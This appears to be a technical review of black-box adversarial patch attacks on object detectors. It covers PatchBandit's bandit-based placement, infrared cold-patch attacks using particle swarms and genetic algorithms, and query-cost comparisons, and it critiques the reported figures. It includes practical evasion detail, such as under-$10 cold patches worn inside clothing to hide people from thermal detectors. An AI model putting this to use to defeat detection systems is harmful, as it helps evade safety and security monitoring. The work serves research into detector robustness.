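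PatchBandit has far too few queries to learn about every position separately. It lays a grid over the image and describes each position by four numbers, φ. These cover how near the position is to the closest object's box and how much it overlaps it, how much the image varies there, and whether the position touches the image's edge. PatchBandit assumes that the expected reward, the drop in the original class's highest score, is a weighted sum of the four numbers. It then learns the weights with a rule like the one that Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, analyse:

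A = I + Σ φφᵀ and b = Σ reward × φ, summed over the positions tried so far

w = a random draw from a normal distribution with mean A⁻¹b and covariance σ²A⁻¹

next position = the one with the largest w · φ

Suppose each position is described by only two numbers, its overlap with the person and its image variation. The chest has (0.8, 0.2), the legs (0.6, 0.1) and the shop window (0, 0.9). The attacker tries the chest first, and the score drops by 0.12. The estimated weights become 0.12 × (0.8, 0.2)/1.68 = (0.057, 0.014), so the predicted reward is 0.049 for the chest, 0.036 for the legs and 0.013 for the window. The prediction for the legs rises without a query there because the legs also overlap the person. The variance of the prediction falls by 40% for the chest but only 2% for the window, so a random draw may still favour the window.

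Sharing information this way saves queries, but PatchBandit cannot distinguish two positions with the same four numbers. If a face and a shoulder overlap the box equally and have similar texture, it treats them as equivalent, even though the detector may rely much more on the face.

Agrawal and Goyal prove an upper bound on how much reward the method loses through poor choices, but the proof assumes that the true weights stay fixed. In PatchBandit the texture improves and the patch grows, so the same position earns more later in the search. The bound would also be of little use in such a short search, because it is larger than the greatest possible loss. It grows as d^(3/2) × √T, which for four numbers (d = 4) and 49 rounds (T = 49) is 8 × 7 = 56 before the logarithmic factors, while choosing the worst position in every round could lose at most 49.

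### One iteration of PatchBandit

The attacker first queries the clean image to find the highest-scoring class and its score, say "person" at 0.92. The patch starts as a small square of random colours. Each iteration then has these steps:

1. Draw the weights and choose the position with the highest predicted reward.
2. Add random noise to the texture to make several variations, paste each at that position and query the detector.
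3. Move the texture towards the noise patterns that earned more than average, and away from those that earned less, as in NES.
4. Stop if the best variation meets the success rule.
5. If the best reward has not improved for a set number of iterations, enlarge the patch to the next size and lay out a new grid.
6. Update A and b with the best variation's reward.

Suppose four variations leave the person's score at 0.90, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.80, giving rewards of 0.02, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.12. PatchBandit subtracts the mean, 0.06, and divides by the standard deviation, which gives weights of −1.07, 0, −0.53 and 1.60. The texture therefore moves mainly towards the noise in the fourth variation and away from the noise in the first. PatchBandit credits the position with 0.12, the highest of the four rewards, so one lucky variation can make a mediocre position look good.

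When the patch grows, PatchBandit enlarges the existing pattern instead of starting again. The patch areas in the paper correspond to squares with sides of 40, 60, 80, 120 and 160 pixels on a 416 × 416 pixel image.

The position numbers use ground-truth boxes, which an outside attacker would have to replace with the boxes the detector returns for the clean image. The detector's boxes might work better in some images. For example, if the highest-scoring "person" is a mannequin, the ground truth has no person box there, so position numbers based on it could place the patch away from the detection it has to remove.

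### Success on the plain image

An attack succeeds only if the original top class's score drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. A person detected at 0.92 therefore has to lose at least 0.82. The 0.25 minimum matters only for clean scores below 0.35, such as an object at 0.30, which has to fall to 0.05 or below.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues apply this rule to the plain image, which is the photograph with the patch pasted in and no other changes. They log results under EOT (changes of angle, scale or lighting) separately, because a good average can hide a failure in the view the camera records. Suppose a patch lowers the person's score to 0 in nine altered views but leaves it at 0.70 in the plain image. The average over the ten views is 0.07, which would pass the 0.10 limit even though the detector still finds the person in the plain image.

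A patch may also work on the plain image but fail after a slight rotation. The results tables give the EOT variant's success rate on plain images but not how often its patches still worked on the altered views. On plain images, the variant did about as well as the standard attack, succeeding 79.3% of the time on YOLOv5 and 87.6% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 77.5% and 89.7% for the standard attack.

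The standard attack had these results:

| Detector | Success | Median patch area (share of the image) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.32% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.32% |

YOLOS, the transformer, resisted the attack best, as L-DETR did against BBNP. The paper does not name the dataset or give the number of images, so readers cannot judge whether such small patches worked against Faster R-CNN because the objects were small.

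Another column lists the drop in confidence for Faster R-CNN as 0.075, which doesn't fit the success rule. Each success requires a drop of at least 0.25, and 89.7% of the attacks succeeded, so the median drop must be at least 0.25 and the mean must be above 0.075. The column may measure something else, or the experiment may not have applied the rule as described. The success rates for Faster R-CNN are therefore less certain than they look.

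### 49 queries or 1,079?

The paper's text gives a median of 49 detector calls for YOLOv5, and one of its tables agrees. Another table gives 1,079 for the same attack. For Faster R-CNN, the two tables give 8 and 177. The larger figures fit a simple pattern:

49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079

8 × 22 + 1 = 177

Judging from these figures, 49 and 8 most likely count iterations. Each iteration would then take 22 calls, mostly for the texture variations, and the extra call would be the one on the clean image. All the YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN variants without EOT fit this formula. The EOT variant fits 31 calls per iteration. The attacker would need those nine additional calls to test one patch in ten views instead of one. This suggests that the search checks only one patch per iteration under EOT, since testing every variation in ten views would take far more calls.

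The published figure for YOLOS is 290 in both tables, which doesn't fit the formula. It also hardly changes with EOT (288), although EOT raises the YOLOv5 figure from 1,079 to 1,582. So 290 probably counts iterations too, which would mean about 6,400 queries if each iteration took 22. YOLOS therefore probably needed about six times as many queries as YOLOv5, although the published figures make it look like about a quarter as many.

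MohajerAnsari and colleagues have released their code, so counting the detector calls in its main loop would settle the question. Until someone publishes that count, 1,079 is the safer figure for YOLOv5.

### Smaller patches or fewer queries

A large patch usually succeeds sooner, but it is easier to notice. The paper tests this trade-off with fixed sizes and with a version that enlarges the patch after a shorter wait. In the table below, the call counts for YOLOS and for all fixed 80-pixel patches are calculated with the formula above:

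| Detector | Patch | Success | Median area | Median calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Standard, grows when stalled | 77.5% | 8.32% | 1,079 |
| YOLOv5 | Faster growth | 77.7% | 8.32% | 529 |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed, 160 pixels | 71.1% | 14.79% | 133 |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed, 80 pixels | 48.2% | 3.70% | 441 |
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 89.7% | 0.92% | 177 |
| Faster R-CNN | Faster growth | 90.0% | 2.08% | 155 |
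| Faster R-CNN | Fixed, 160 pixels | 79.6% | 14.79% | 111 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fixed, 80 pixels | 66.2% | 3.70% | 111 |
| YOLOS | Standard | 59.1% | 8.32% | about 6,400 |
| YOLOS | Faster growth | 60.8% | 14.79% | about 1,050 |
| YOLOS | Fixed, 160 pixels | 55.4% | 14.79% | about 770 |
| YOLOS | Fixed, 80 pixels | 36.0% | 3.70% | about 4,400 |

On YOLOv5, the standard attack makes about eight times as many calls as the fixed 160-pixel patch, but its patch covers 44% less of the image. Many of those calls seem avoidable, because growing the patch faster halves their number without changing the median area or the success rate. The standard attack evidently makes too many calls with a small patch before enlarging it. On YOLOS, faster growth cuts the calls by about five sixths, but the median patch reaches the largest size.

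The standard attack also succeeds more often than the fixed 160-pixel patch on all three detectors, although its patches can't grow beyond 160 pixels. This may be because a pattern that has already improved at a smaller size gives the large patch a better start, or because the standard attack uses more queries.

The published median patch area, 8.32% of the image, probably includes images on which the attack failed. On YOLOv5, the paper's graph shows success on 43–50% of images by the time the patch reaches 80 pixels a side (3.70% of the image), and on 65–70% at full size. More than half of the successful patches were therefore no larger than 3.70% of the image. The published median fits a count of all images, in which the failures end with large patches. If so, successful attacks on YOLOv5 would typically use smaller patches than that median suggests.

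The paper also multiplies the median queries by the median area to get a joint cost. Its main table gives 6.8 for YOLOv5 and 24.1 for YOLOS, but it calculates them differently. For YOLOv5, it divides both the iterations and the area by the success rate before multiplying them, while for YOLOS it multiplies the plain medians. With the plain medians, YOLOv5 has a joint cost of 4.1.

### Without contextual placement

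One variant drops the four numbers that describe each position and, according to its label in the table, chooses positions with an ε-greedy rule:

| Detector | Success with contextual placement | Success without | Queries with | Queries without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 1,079 | 1,013 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 89.6% | 177 | 353 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 61.3% | 290 (probably iterations) | 283 (probably iterations) |

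Contextual placement halves the queries on Faster R-CNN but saves none on the other two detectors, and it doesn't raise the success rate on any of the three by more than 0.1 points. For the way MohajerAnsari and colleagues choose the position, only the Faster R-CNN result supports their conclusion that placement plays a key role in the attack's efficiency. The comparison doesn't show that position itself is unimportant, because the variant without contextual placement still tries different positions.

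The variant appears to need no ground-truth boxes during the search, so an outside attacker could achieve most of PatchBandit's success using only the information the detector returns.

### Disruption or simple covering

HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, a guide for people who test vision models, warns that a patch can work just by covering the object. This is especially a problem for PatchBandit because contextual placement can put the patch on the object. A 160-pixel patch could cover all of a bottle or a distant pedestrian, and any opaque square would then work.

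The iteration counts add to the doubt. With a fixed 160-pixel patch, attacks on YOLOv5 that started from random colours took a median of only six iterations. The patch has 76,800 values, so if an iteration tests about 20 variations, the error in the estimated gradient is roughly 90 times as long as the gradient, even under the favourable assumption that the variations come in mirrored pairs. Six such steps can hardly have produced a carefully adapted pattern. More likely, many of these attacks worked because the patch covered the object, or because one of the hundred or so nearly random patches tried happened to be enough.

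Covering the object less obviously explains why 40-pixel patches often worked on Faster R-CNN, unless the objects were small. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no blank or random patch as a control. A fair control would place unoptimised squares of the same sizes on the same images, using the same number of queries to find a good position. The difference in success would show how much the texture search contributes.

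### Four photographs of a printed patch

The print test is a pilot with four conditions. MohajerAnsari and colleagues optimised a patch for a bottle entirely on a computer, printed it and photographed it on three bottles. Without the patch, YOLOv5 recognised the bottles with scores above 0.90. With it, the top predictions were:

| Bottle | Distance | Angle | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 cm | 0° | chair, 0.59 |
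| Original | 50 cm | 10° | TV monitor, 0.35 |
| New bottle 1 | 54 cm | 0° | bottle, 0.41, wrong box / low confidence |
| New bottle 2 | 54 cm | 0° | bottle, 0.81, wrong box |

Under the paper's rule for digital attacks, the attack fails on the two new bottles because "bottle" still scores far above 0.10. It may succeed on the original bottle in both photographs, but the top prediction alone doesn't show whether a lower-scoring "bottle" box remained. So at most two of the four conditions meet the paper's standard, and none includes a plain printed square for comparison.

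The conditions also vary little, with distances differing by 14 cm and angles by 10°. Schack and colleagues tested gradient-trained patches under more varied conditions. Their patch for YOLOv3 still worked when turned up to 40° around two axes, but lost its effect beyond 20° around the third. It also stopped working when bright light overexposed the camera's image, though it kept working in a digital version of the same test.

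### One photograph against many

MohajerAnsari and colleagues compare their 49 calls with about 110,000 queries for BBNP and describe the difference as more than three orders of magnitude. With 1,079 calls, the difference is a factor of about 100. Even this comparison is uneven, because Lapid and colleagues used the 110,000 queries for a universal patch.

PatchBandit has to start a new search for every photograph. At 1,079 queries each, about 102 photographs take as many queries as the 110,000 given for BBNP's whole search, and a camera that records 25 images a second takes that many in about four seconds. If the 110,000 counts candidate evaluations instead of detector calls, BBNP uses more queries than that, and PatchBandit matches its total only after more photographs.

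The success measures differ too. BBNP's 23.2 is Tiny-YOLOv3's remaining AP for people across a test set, while PatchBandit's 77.5% is the share of individual images on which YOLOv5 lost its top class. PatchBandit suits an attacker who can alter one known image, such as a picture for upload, before the detector receives it.

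## Infrared patches described by a few shape parameters

PatchBandit has to choose a colour for every pixel of its patch, but most of those choices make no difference to a thermal infrared camera. The camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres and shows it as a greyscale image. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the brightness depends on a surface's temperature and emissivity, which is how readily the material radiates heat. A printed pattern has almost the same temperature and emissivity everywhere, so it barely shows up.

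An attacker therefore needs other materials. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists thermal insulation, boards of small light bulbs, and materials with different emissivities. The query-based attacks below use cold patches, which stay at about 24 °C for hours and look black against a warm body. The wearer sticks them inside clothing, where only a thermal camera can detect them. Fine texture would blur because heat spreads and thermal cameras have low resolution, so the attacker mainly has to choose a shape and a position.

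### From pixels to shapes

AdvIC, from *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (Hu and Shi, 2023), draws two quadratic Bézier curves on the person. Each curve runs between two endpoints and bends towards a third point, so the attack searches for six points, or 12 numbers. AdvIG, from *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), uses two straight lines (8 numbers), a triangle (6) or an ellipse (4). AdvGrid, from *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024), lays an 8 × 8 grid over the clothing and either fills each cell with a cold patch or leaves it empty.

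*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines cells and curves in the Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA). The attack uses a 6 × 6 grid that is a quarter as wide as the person's bounding box is tall. Each cell is on or off, and each of its edges is a Bézier curve with its ends fixed at the cell's corners. The search can move the curve's middle control point only at right angles to the edge, by at most 0.45 of a cell's width. At 0.5, the control points of opposite edges could meet in the centre of the cell, and the cell could collapse.

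The curve moves only half as far as its control point. On a person 120 pixels tall, about the smallest in the main test data, a cell is 5 pixels wide and an edge bends by at most about one pixel. If neighbouring cells share edges, the grid has 84 edges, so UPPA searches up to 36 + 84 = 120 numbers, about as many as in BBNP's latent vector.

Gradient estimates handle on-or-off choices badly because the detector's score stays flat and then jumps. Suppose the search stores a number for each cell and places a cold patch there if the number is at least 0.5. If the number is 0.40 and the search tests 0.39 and 0.41, the cell stays empty both times and the estimated gradient is zero. If the number is 0.495, the search tests 0.485 and 0.505, and only the second fills the cell. If that changes the person's score by 0.10, the estimate is 0.10/0.02 = 5. In AdvIG, the on-or-off choice depends on whether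 part of a shape lies inside the person's outline. Tiliwalidi and colleagues rejected gradient estimation because they expected the gradient to explode.

### One step of a particle swarm

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) only needs to know which of two candidates scored better. It moves a group of candidates, called particles, through the space of possible patches. Each particle has a position, which is its list of shape parameters, and a velocity, which is its latest change. It remembers the best position it has found, and all particles know the best position that any of them has found. In every round,

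new velocity = ω × velocity + c₁r₁ × (particle's best − position) + c₂r₂ × (swarm's best − position)

new position = position + new velocity

UPPA uses ω = 0.9, c₁ = 1.6, c₂ = 1.4 and r₁ = r₂ = 0.5, so the three terms have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Here is one step for an edge and a cell of the same particle, with invented positions and a cell width of 10 pixels:

| | Edge offset (pixels) | Cell value |
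|---|---|---|
| Position | 2.0 | 0.40 (off) |
| Velocity | 1.0 | 0 |
| Particle's best | 3.0 | 0.20 (off) |
| Swarm's best | 4.0 | 1.00 (on) |
| New velocity | 0.9 + 0.8 + 1.4 = 3.1 | 0 − 0.16 + 0.42 = 0.26 |
| New position | 5.1, clipped to 4.5 | 0.66 (on) |

The attacker draws the new pattern, queries the detector and updates the particle's and the swarm's best positions if the confidence has fallen. The cell has switched on because the swarm's best pattern has a cold patch there, even though the particle's own best doesn't.

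Particle swarms usually draw r₁ and r₂ at random in every round. UPPA fixes them, so only the starting swarm is random. If the best positions stayed the same, a particle would swing back and forth past them, with the swings shrinking by only about 5% per round. After UPPA's ten rounds, the swings would still be 59% of their original size, so the search stops long before the swarm settles.

### Selection, crossover and mutation

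AdvGrid uses a genetic algorithm, as GARSDC did for pixel changes. It represents each pattern as a string of 64 zeros and ones and starts with 50 random strings.

Selection removes every pattern that leaves the detector's confidence in the person above 0.8 and puts a new random one in its place. Crossover pairs the remaining strings and, with a probability of 0.6, swaps everything after a random cut. For example, if two eight-cell strings are cut after the third cell, 110|01010 and 001|10110 become 11010110 and 00101010. Mutation picks one cell per string and flips it with a probability of 0.1.

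Crossover can join the top half of one good pattern to the bottom half of another in a single step, while particle swarm optimization moves each particle towards the best patterns in all its parameters at once. But AdvGrid's selection rule is loose, so a pattern that lowers the detector's confidence to 0.55 is no more likely to pass on its cells than one that leaves it at 0.79.

### One pattern for many people

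AdvIC, AdvIG and AdvGrid search for a new pattern for each image. UPPA searches for a universal patch. For each candidate, it draws the pattern on N people under L random transformations and averages the confidence scores:

loss = (1/NL) × Σ confidence, over all people and transformations

fitness = 1 − loss

The transformations include changes in scale and position, sensor noise, and a thin plate spline, which bends the pattern the way a fold in clothing would. UPPA needs no gradients or other internal information from the detector.

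Hu and colleagues count a person as hidden if the confidence falls below 0.5. As with Lapid and colleagues' sum, the pattern with the lowest average confidence doesn't always hide the most people.

The swarm has 50 particles, so the starting round and ten updates take 550 candidate evaluations. Each evaluation takes N × L detector calls, where N is the number of people and L is the number of transformations. Hu and colleagues don't give L, but if L were 10, a search with 150 people would need 825,000 calls. The wearer needs no further queries after the search.

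### UPPA on edited images

For the digital tests, Hu and colleagues drew black blocks on thermal photographs from five datasets and attacked nine detectors, using a separate pattern for each combination of detector and dataset. On the street scenes of FLIR v1.3, UPPA hid 89.91% of people from Faster R-CNN, 62.42% from YOLOv3 and 20.20% from the transformer DETR. The average over the nine detectors was 58.75%. But on a dataset of night scenes, UPPA hid 72.22% of people from another transformer, Deformable DETR.

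The patterns still worked well on new photographs. The one made for YOLOv3 on FLIR v1.3 hid an average of 49.1% of people in the other four collections, compared with 53.6% for patterns made on those collections.

Transfer between detectors is harder to judge. A pattern made on DETR appears to hide 72.22% of people from YOLOv3, more than the pattern made on YOLOv3 itself. But the percentages for the DETR pattern are consistent with groups of 20 people or fewer, which suggests that Hu and colleagues tested it only on people it had already hidden from DETR, who were probably the easiest to hide.

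The choice of search method affects the result less than the size of the patch. Random search with the same blocks reached 55.41% on YOLOv3, 7 points less than PSO. Widening the patch from a quarter to a third of the person's height gave 78.34% with a 7 × 7 grid.

### The four attacks compared

All results below are for detectors the researchers trained on thermal photographs of people. "Edited images" means a program drew the shape, and "real wearers" means people wore cold patches in front of a thermal camera.

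| Attack | Numbers searched | Optimiser | YOLOv3, edited images: success (average queries) | DETR, edited images | YOLOv3, real wearers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIC (December 2023) | 12 | PSO | 94.8% (67.8) | 33.3% | 67.2% |
| AdvIG, two lines (March 2024) | 8 | PSO | 93.1% (71.7) | 42.4% | 61.1% |
| AdvIG, triangle | 6 | PSO | 86.8% (113.1) | 41.4% | 61.2% |
| AdvIG, ellipse | 4 | PSO | 100% (2.6) | 58.6% | 96.2% |
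| AdvGrid (July 2024) | 64, all on or off | Genetic algorithm | 80.0% (117.5) | 6.1% | 91.9% |
| UPPA (March 2026) | up to 120 | PSO | 62.4% (one pattern for all) | 20.2% | 92.6% |

(Another table in the AdvIG paper gives 91.3% for the lines and 133.1 queries for the triangle.)

UPPA's single pattern has to work on everyone, so its lower rate on YOLOv3 doesn't make it a worse attack. When Hu and colleagues adapted three older attacks, including AdvIC and AdvGrid, to use one shared pattern, UPPA beat the best of them by about 10 points on average.

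The low query counts are weak evidence of how well the optimisers work. AdvGrid tests at most 50 × 10 = 500 patterns per image. If each failed attack counts as 500 queries, the successful ones took about 22 queries on average. More than half of them must then have ended within the first 50 random patterns, before any crossover. AdvIG's ellipse needed only 2.6 queries on average, so almost any random ellipse was enough. The search also chooses both axis lengths, so it can use a large ellipse.

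The choice of shape may also matter less than it seems. Hu and Shi also tested two straight lines on YOLOv3 and got 76.1%, while AdvIG got 93.1% with the same optimiser and the same settings for ω, c₁ and c₂. Details such as line thickness may explain the gap. Hu and Shi conclude that curves work best, but a circle does better in their table, with 97.2% and 21.2 queries.

### Cold patches on real people

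In all four studies, the researchers completed the search on edited images before making the patches. The tests with real wearers therefore show whether a finished pattern still works once manufactured, not whether an attacker could run the search with a physical patch.

UPPA's test used 232 thermal images of people wearing the patches, taken from 4.8 to 8.4 metres away. The success rate was 100% up to 6 metres and fell to 85.29% at 8.4 metres. Hu and colleagues report an overall success rate of 92.59%, although the rates for the seven distances average about 95%.

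AdvGrid's test covered more angles. Tiliwalidi and colleagues repeated the grid around the clothing and photographed the wearer from 12 directions at six distances, from 6 to 11 metres. The attack succeeded every time in 34 of the 72 combinations of direction and distance, and its lowest success rate was 49.3%. AdvIC was much less reliable, succeeding 28.3% of the time at 5.4 metres and 100% at 7.8 metres.

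Both UPPA and AdvGrid did better on real people than on edited images, although a pattern normally gets weaker when it is manufactured. This is probably because the real scenes were easier. Hu and Shi give this explanation for their own tests, in which the people looked similar and the backgrounds were simple, while the photographs in the dataset were more varied. The success rate above 90% therefore applies to a few wearers in simple scenes and may be much lower on a busy street.

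AdvIG offers some evidence that the layout of cold patches matters, not just how much of the body they cover, at least for YOLOv3. Its ellipse used 12 cold patches and hid the wearer in 96.2% of cases, while HCB, an older attack with blocks on a nine-cell grid, used 14 and hid the wearer in 51.6%.

### How many parameters are enough

Tiliwalidi and colleagues varied the number of cells in AdvGrid while keeping its overall width the same:

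| Grid | Success on YOLOv3, edited images | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 (4 cells) | 40.56% | 297.92 |
| 4 × 4 (16 cells) | 83.89% | 93.97 |
| 8 × 8 (64 cells) | 80.00% | 117.53 |
| 14 × 14 (196 cells) | 60.00% | 209.48 |

Four cells allow only 16 patterns, too few to hide most people. One of the 16 is a solid black square, which the search would almost certainly have tried. Since the 4 × 4 grid succeeded twice as often without covering a larger area, its patterns must do more than block the view of the body. With 196 cells, the attack got worse again. The search may have been too short for so many choices, or the cells may have been so small that they looked almost evenly grey to the camera.

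A patch with few parameters is also easy to build. The materials for AdvIC and AdvIG cost less than $5, and those for AdvGrid less than $10. Tiliwalidi and colleagues chose an 8 × 8 grid even though a 4 × 4 grid was slightly stronger in digital tests. The 4 × 4 grid has larger empty areas, which distort the pattern when the camera sees the wearer from the side.

Chen and colleagues object that searches like PSO restrict attackers to simple shapes, which they consider too crude to disrupt a detector in cluttered scenes. Their own attack, which has full access to the detector, replaces each on-or-off choice with a probability and adjusts it using gradients. But their physical patch is a 6 × 4 array of panels that change emissivity electrically, and its 24 cells allow far fewer patterns than AdvGrid's 64 cells, so at least in this case the hardware limits the patterns more than the search does.

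### Which optimiser is best?

Two of the studies compare optimisers on YOLOv3 using edited images. Both include differential evolution, which makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third.

| Optimiser | AdvGrid: success (average queries) | UPPA: success |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 58.56% (253.29) | 55.41% |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.00% (117.53) | 54.78% |
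| Particle swarm | 62.54% (188.41) | 62.42% |
| Differential evolution | 74.72% (143.26) | 61.78% |

In each study, the optimizer the researchers chose performs best. The genetic algorithm is best for AdvGrid but worst for UPPA, where particle swarm is best. This may be because AdvGrid has only on-or-off choices, which suit crossover, while UPPA also has offsets that can change gradually. However, UPPA's percentages are consistent with a test on 157 people, in which case particle swarm beat differential evolution by one person and random search by 11.

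Neither study states that every optimiser had the same query budget, and AdvGrid's figures suggest that they may not have. If failures count as 500 queries for all four, particle swarm's successful attacks took fewer than two queries on average, while random search's took 79. Both methods should start with random patterns, so their first few queries should have had similar success. Either the limits differed or the searches started differently. To find the best optimiser, researchers would have to give each one the same starting patterns and number of detector calls, then repeat the test with several random starts.

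## Query costs compared with attacks on classifiers

Query counts are even harder to compare between detectors and image classifiers than between optimisers on one detector, because researchers count different things, stop at different limits and define success differently. Liang and colleagues argue that detectors take many more queries to attack. Published counts show a gap in that direction, though much of it could come from how the researchers counted.

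### Counting detector calls

For most of the searches described so far, the cost is a product of four numbers:

detector calls = steps × variations per step × images per variation × transformations per image

A step is one update of the patch. Random search tests one variation per step, while NES and particle swarms test dozens. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which protects classifiers from score-based attacks, also notes that producing one new candidate can take several queries, so the number of steps in an attack may be smaller than its query budget.

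| Attack | Steps | Variations per step | Images per variation | Transformations per image | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, one image | up to 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | up to 10,000 |
| PatchBandit on YOLOv5, median | 49 | about 22 | 1 | 1 | 1,079 with the clean image |
| BBNP | 1,000 | 110 | B (not stated) | 1 | 110,000 × B |
| UPPA | 11 | 50 | N | L | 550 × N × L |

An attacker can limit the extra calls by testing only some patches in multiple views. PatchBandit's EOT variant probably tests only one patch per step in ten views. It takes a median of 249 calls to Faster R-CNN, 41% more than the standard attack. Testing all of the roughly 22 patch variations per step in ten views would take about 1,760 calls over the same eight steps.

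### How many calls BBNP makes

Lapid and colleagues gave every black-box attack in their comparison a budget of 110,000 queries, which they derive from a population of 110 and 1,000 epochs. That product contains only the variations and the steps. In their pseudocode, the loss of each variation is an average over a set of photographs, and the detector has to process each photograph separately. The paper does not give the number of photographs per variation, B, so the total can only be written as 110,000 × B. For an attacker who gets 25 answers a second, it would mean:

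| Photographs per variation (B) | Detector calls | Time at 25 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110,000 | 1.2 hours |
| 8 | 880,000 | 10 hours |
| 32 | 3.5 million | 39 hours |
| 100 | 11 million | 5 days |

An epoch normally means one pass through all the training photographs. If Lapid and colleagues use the word that way, B is the size of the whole training set, even if their program processes the photographs in small batches. The pseudocode fits this reading. If each epoch instead uses only one batch, B is the batch size.

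PatchBandit would then reach BBNP's query total after about 102 × B photographs. With B = 100, that is roughly 10,200 photographs, or nearly seven minutes of video at 25 frames per second.

The figure of 110,000 evaluations also covers the whole run. BBNP doesn't stop when a patch is good enough, and Lapid and colleagues keep the most effective patch from the run, which may have appeared long before the end. BBNP's runs may also have differed in length. The best result on Tiny-YOLOv4 came from a population of 70, which uses 70,000 evaluations in 1,000 epochs and would need about 1,570 epochs to reach 110,000.

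A universal attack does not have to test each variation on many images. *You Only Query Once* (2021) makes universal perturbations for classifiers by querying a sequence of different images once each. The perturbations fooled ImageNet classifiers on more than 60–70% of inputs. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the success rate was above 20% with one query per image and 66% with two, possibly because two queries allow the attacker to test a variation and its opposite on the same image. The difference between the two scores then comes only from the perturbation, whereas scores from different images also differ because some images are easier to misclassify.

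BBNP could therefore use B = 1, but the search would be noisier, because a variation tested on a small, distant pedestrian would look better than an equally good one tested on a large pedestrian near the camera.

### The number of values to search

Measuring every value separately takes two evaluations per value, which means 240 evaluations for BBNP's latent vector and 393,216 for a 256 × 256 colour patch. The latter is more than three times BBNP's entire budget of 110,000 evaluations, and it would let the attacker update the patch only once.

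Random variations, as in NES, change all the values at once, so the attacker can start updating the patch much sooner, though in a less accurate direction. The last column of the table shows how much a short step in the estimated direction lowers the objective, compared with a step of the same length in the exact direction. The comparison is for 55 mirrored pairs and an objective that is roughly linear over the step.

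| Values searched | Evaluations to measure each value | Complete measurements within 110,000 evaluations | Progress per step with 110 random variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (BBNP's latent vector) | 240 | 458 | 56% |
| 4,800 (40 × 40 colour patch) | 9,600 | 11 | 11% |
| 196,608 (256 × 256 colour patch) | 393,216 | 0 | 1.7% |

For the largest patch, the attacker gets 1.7% of the progress for 0.03% of the evaluations, or about 60 times as much progress per evaluation. The gain is smaller in practice because nearly all of each step moves the patch in directions that don't help, which does harm on a curved objective unless the steps are short. In the simplest model of such an objective, the attacker has to shorten the steps so much that the advantage disappears for the largest patch. Random sampling helps most when the objective is close to linear or when a small improvement is enough to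 succeed.

This part of the cost is the same for classifiers, because a 40 × 40 patch has 4,800 values whichever model it attacks. Researchers who attack classifiers also try to search fewer values. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents DevoPatch, which uses only the classifier's top label. A patch attack on a classifier has to find a position, a shape and a pattern. DevoPatch takes the pattern from an existing picture of the class the attacker wants the model to report, and searches only for the four whole numbers that set two corners of a rectangle.

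### The same search on classifiers and detectors

Two papers that ran Square Attack come closest to a direct comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues used it on ImageNet classifiers, and Liang and colleagues used it on detectors as a baseline for PRFA. Both allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.05. The changes cover the whole image, so neither experiment tests a patch.

| Target | Query limit | Average queries | Median queries | Failed attacks |
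|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN, classifier | 10,000 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, classifier | 10,000 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| Inception v3, classifier | 10,000 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| YOLOv3, detector | 4,000 | 3,192 | not given | not given |
| ATSS, detector | 4,000 | 3,505 | not given | not given |
| FCOS, detector | 4,000 | 3,578 | not given | not given |
| Faster R-CNN, detector | 4,000 | 3,786 | not given | not given |

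PRFA averaged between 2,949 and 3,500 queries on the same four detectors. The Faster R-CNN in this test extracts its features with a ResNet-50, so the comparison with the ResNet-50 classifier is the fairest in the table. Square Attack took 52 times as many queries on this detector as on the classifier.

That factor reflects several differences at once. An attack on the classifier succeeded as soon as any wrong label ranked first. For the detector, Liang and colleagues define success as defeating every box returned for every object in the image. Their 100 COCO photographs also include small and densely packed objects.

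The two papers also treat failures differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues average queries over successful attacks only. Liang and colleagues don't state their rule, but their averages must include failures. On three of the four detectors, NES averaged exactly 4,000 queries, its limit, and another method averaged exactly 4,040, also its limit. If these averages covered only successes, every successful attack would have had to succeed on its last allowed query.

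On the classifiers in the table, this makes little difference. Counting Inception v3's 0.3% of failures as 10,000 queries each would raise the average from 197 to about 226. It matters much more when many attacks fail. In another test on Inception v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, and compared Square Attack with an attack called SimBA-DCT:

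| Average queries on Inception v3 | Square Attack (7.1% failed) | SimBA-DCT (35.5% failed) |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own successes | 1,100 | 651 |
| Only images on which all the compared attacks succeeded | 352 | 647 |
| All images, with failures counted as 10,000 | about 1,730 | about 3,970 |

SimBA-DCT appears to use fewer queries in the first row because its average leaves out the hard images on which it failed. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out this bias and correct for it in the second row. The third row is calculated from their figures.

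### Averages close to the limit

When failures count as 4,000 queries, an average near 4,000 says little about how long a successful attack takes. PRFA averaged 3,331 queries on Faster R-CNN, and very different outcomes could produce that figure:

| If successful attacks took on average | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 500 queries | 19% |
| 1,000 queries | 22% |
| 2,000 queries | 33% |
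| 3,000 queries | 67% |

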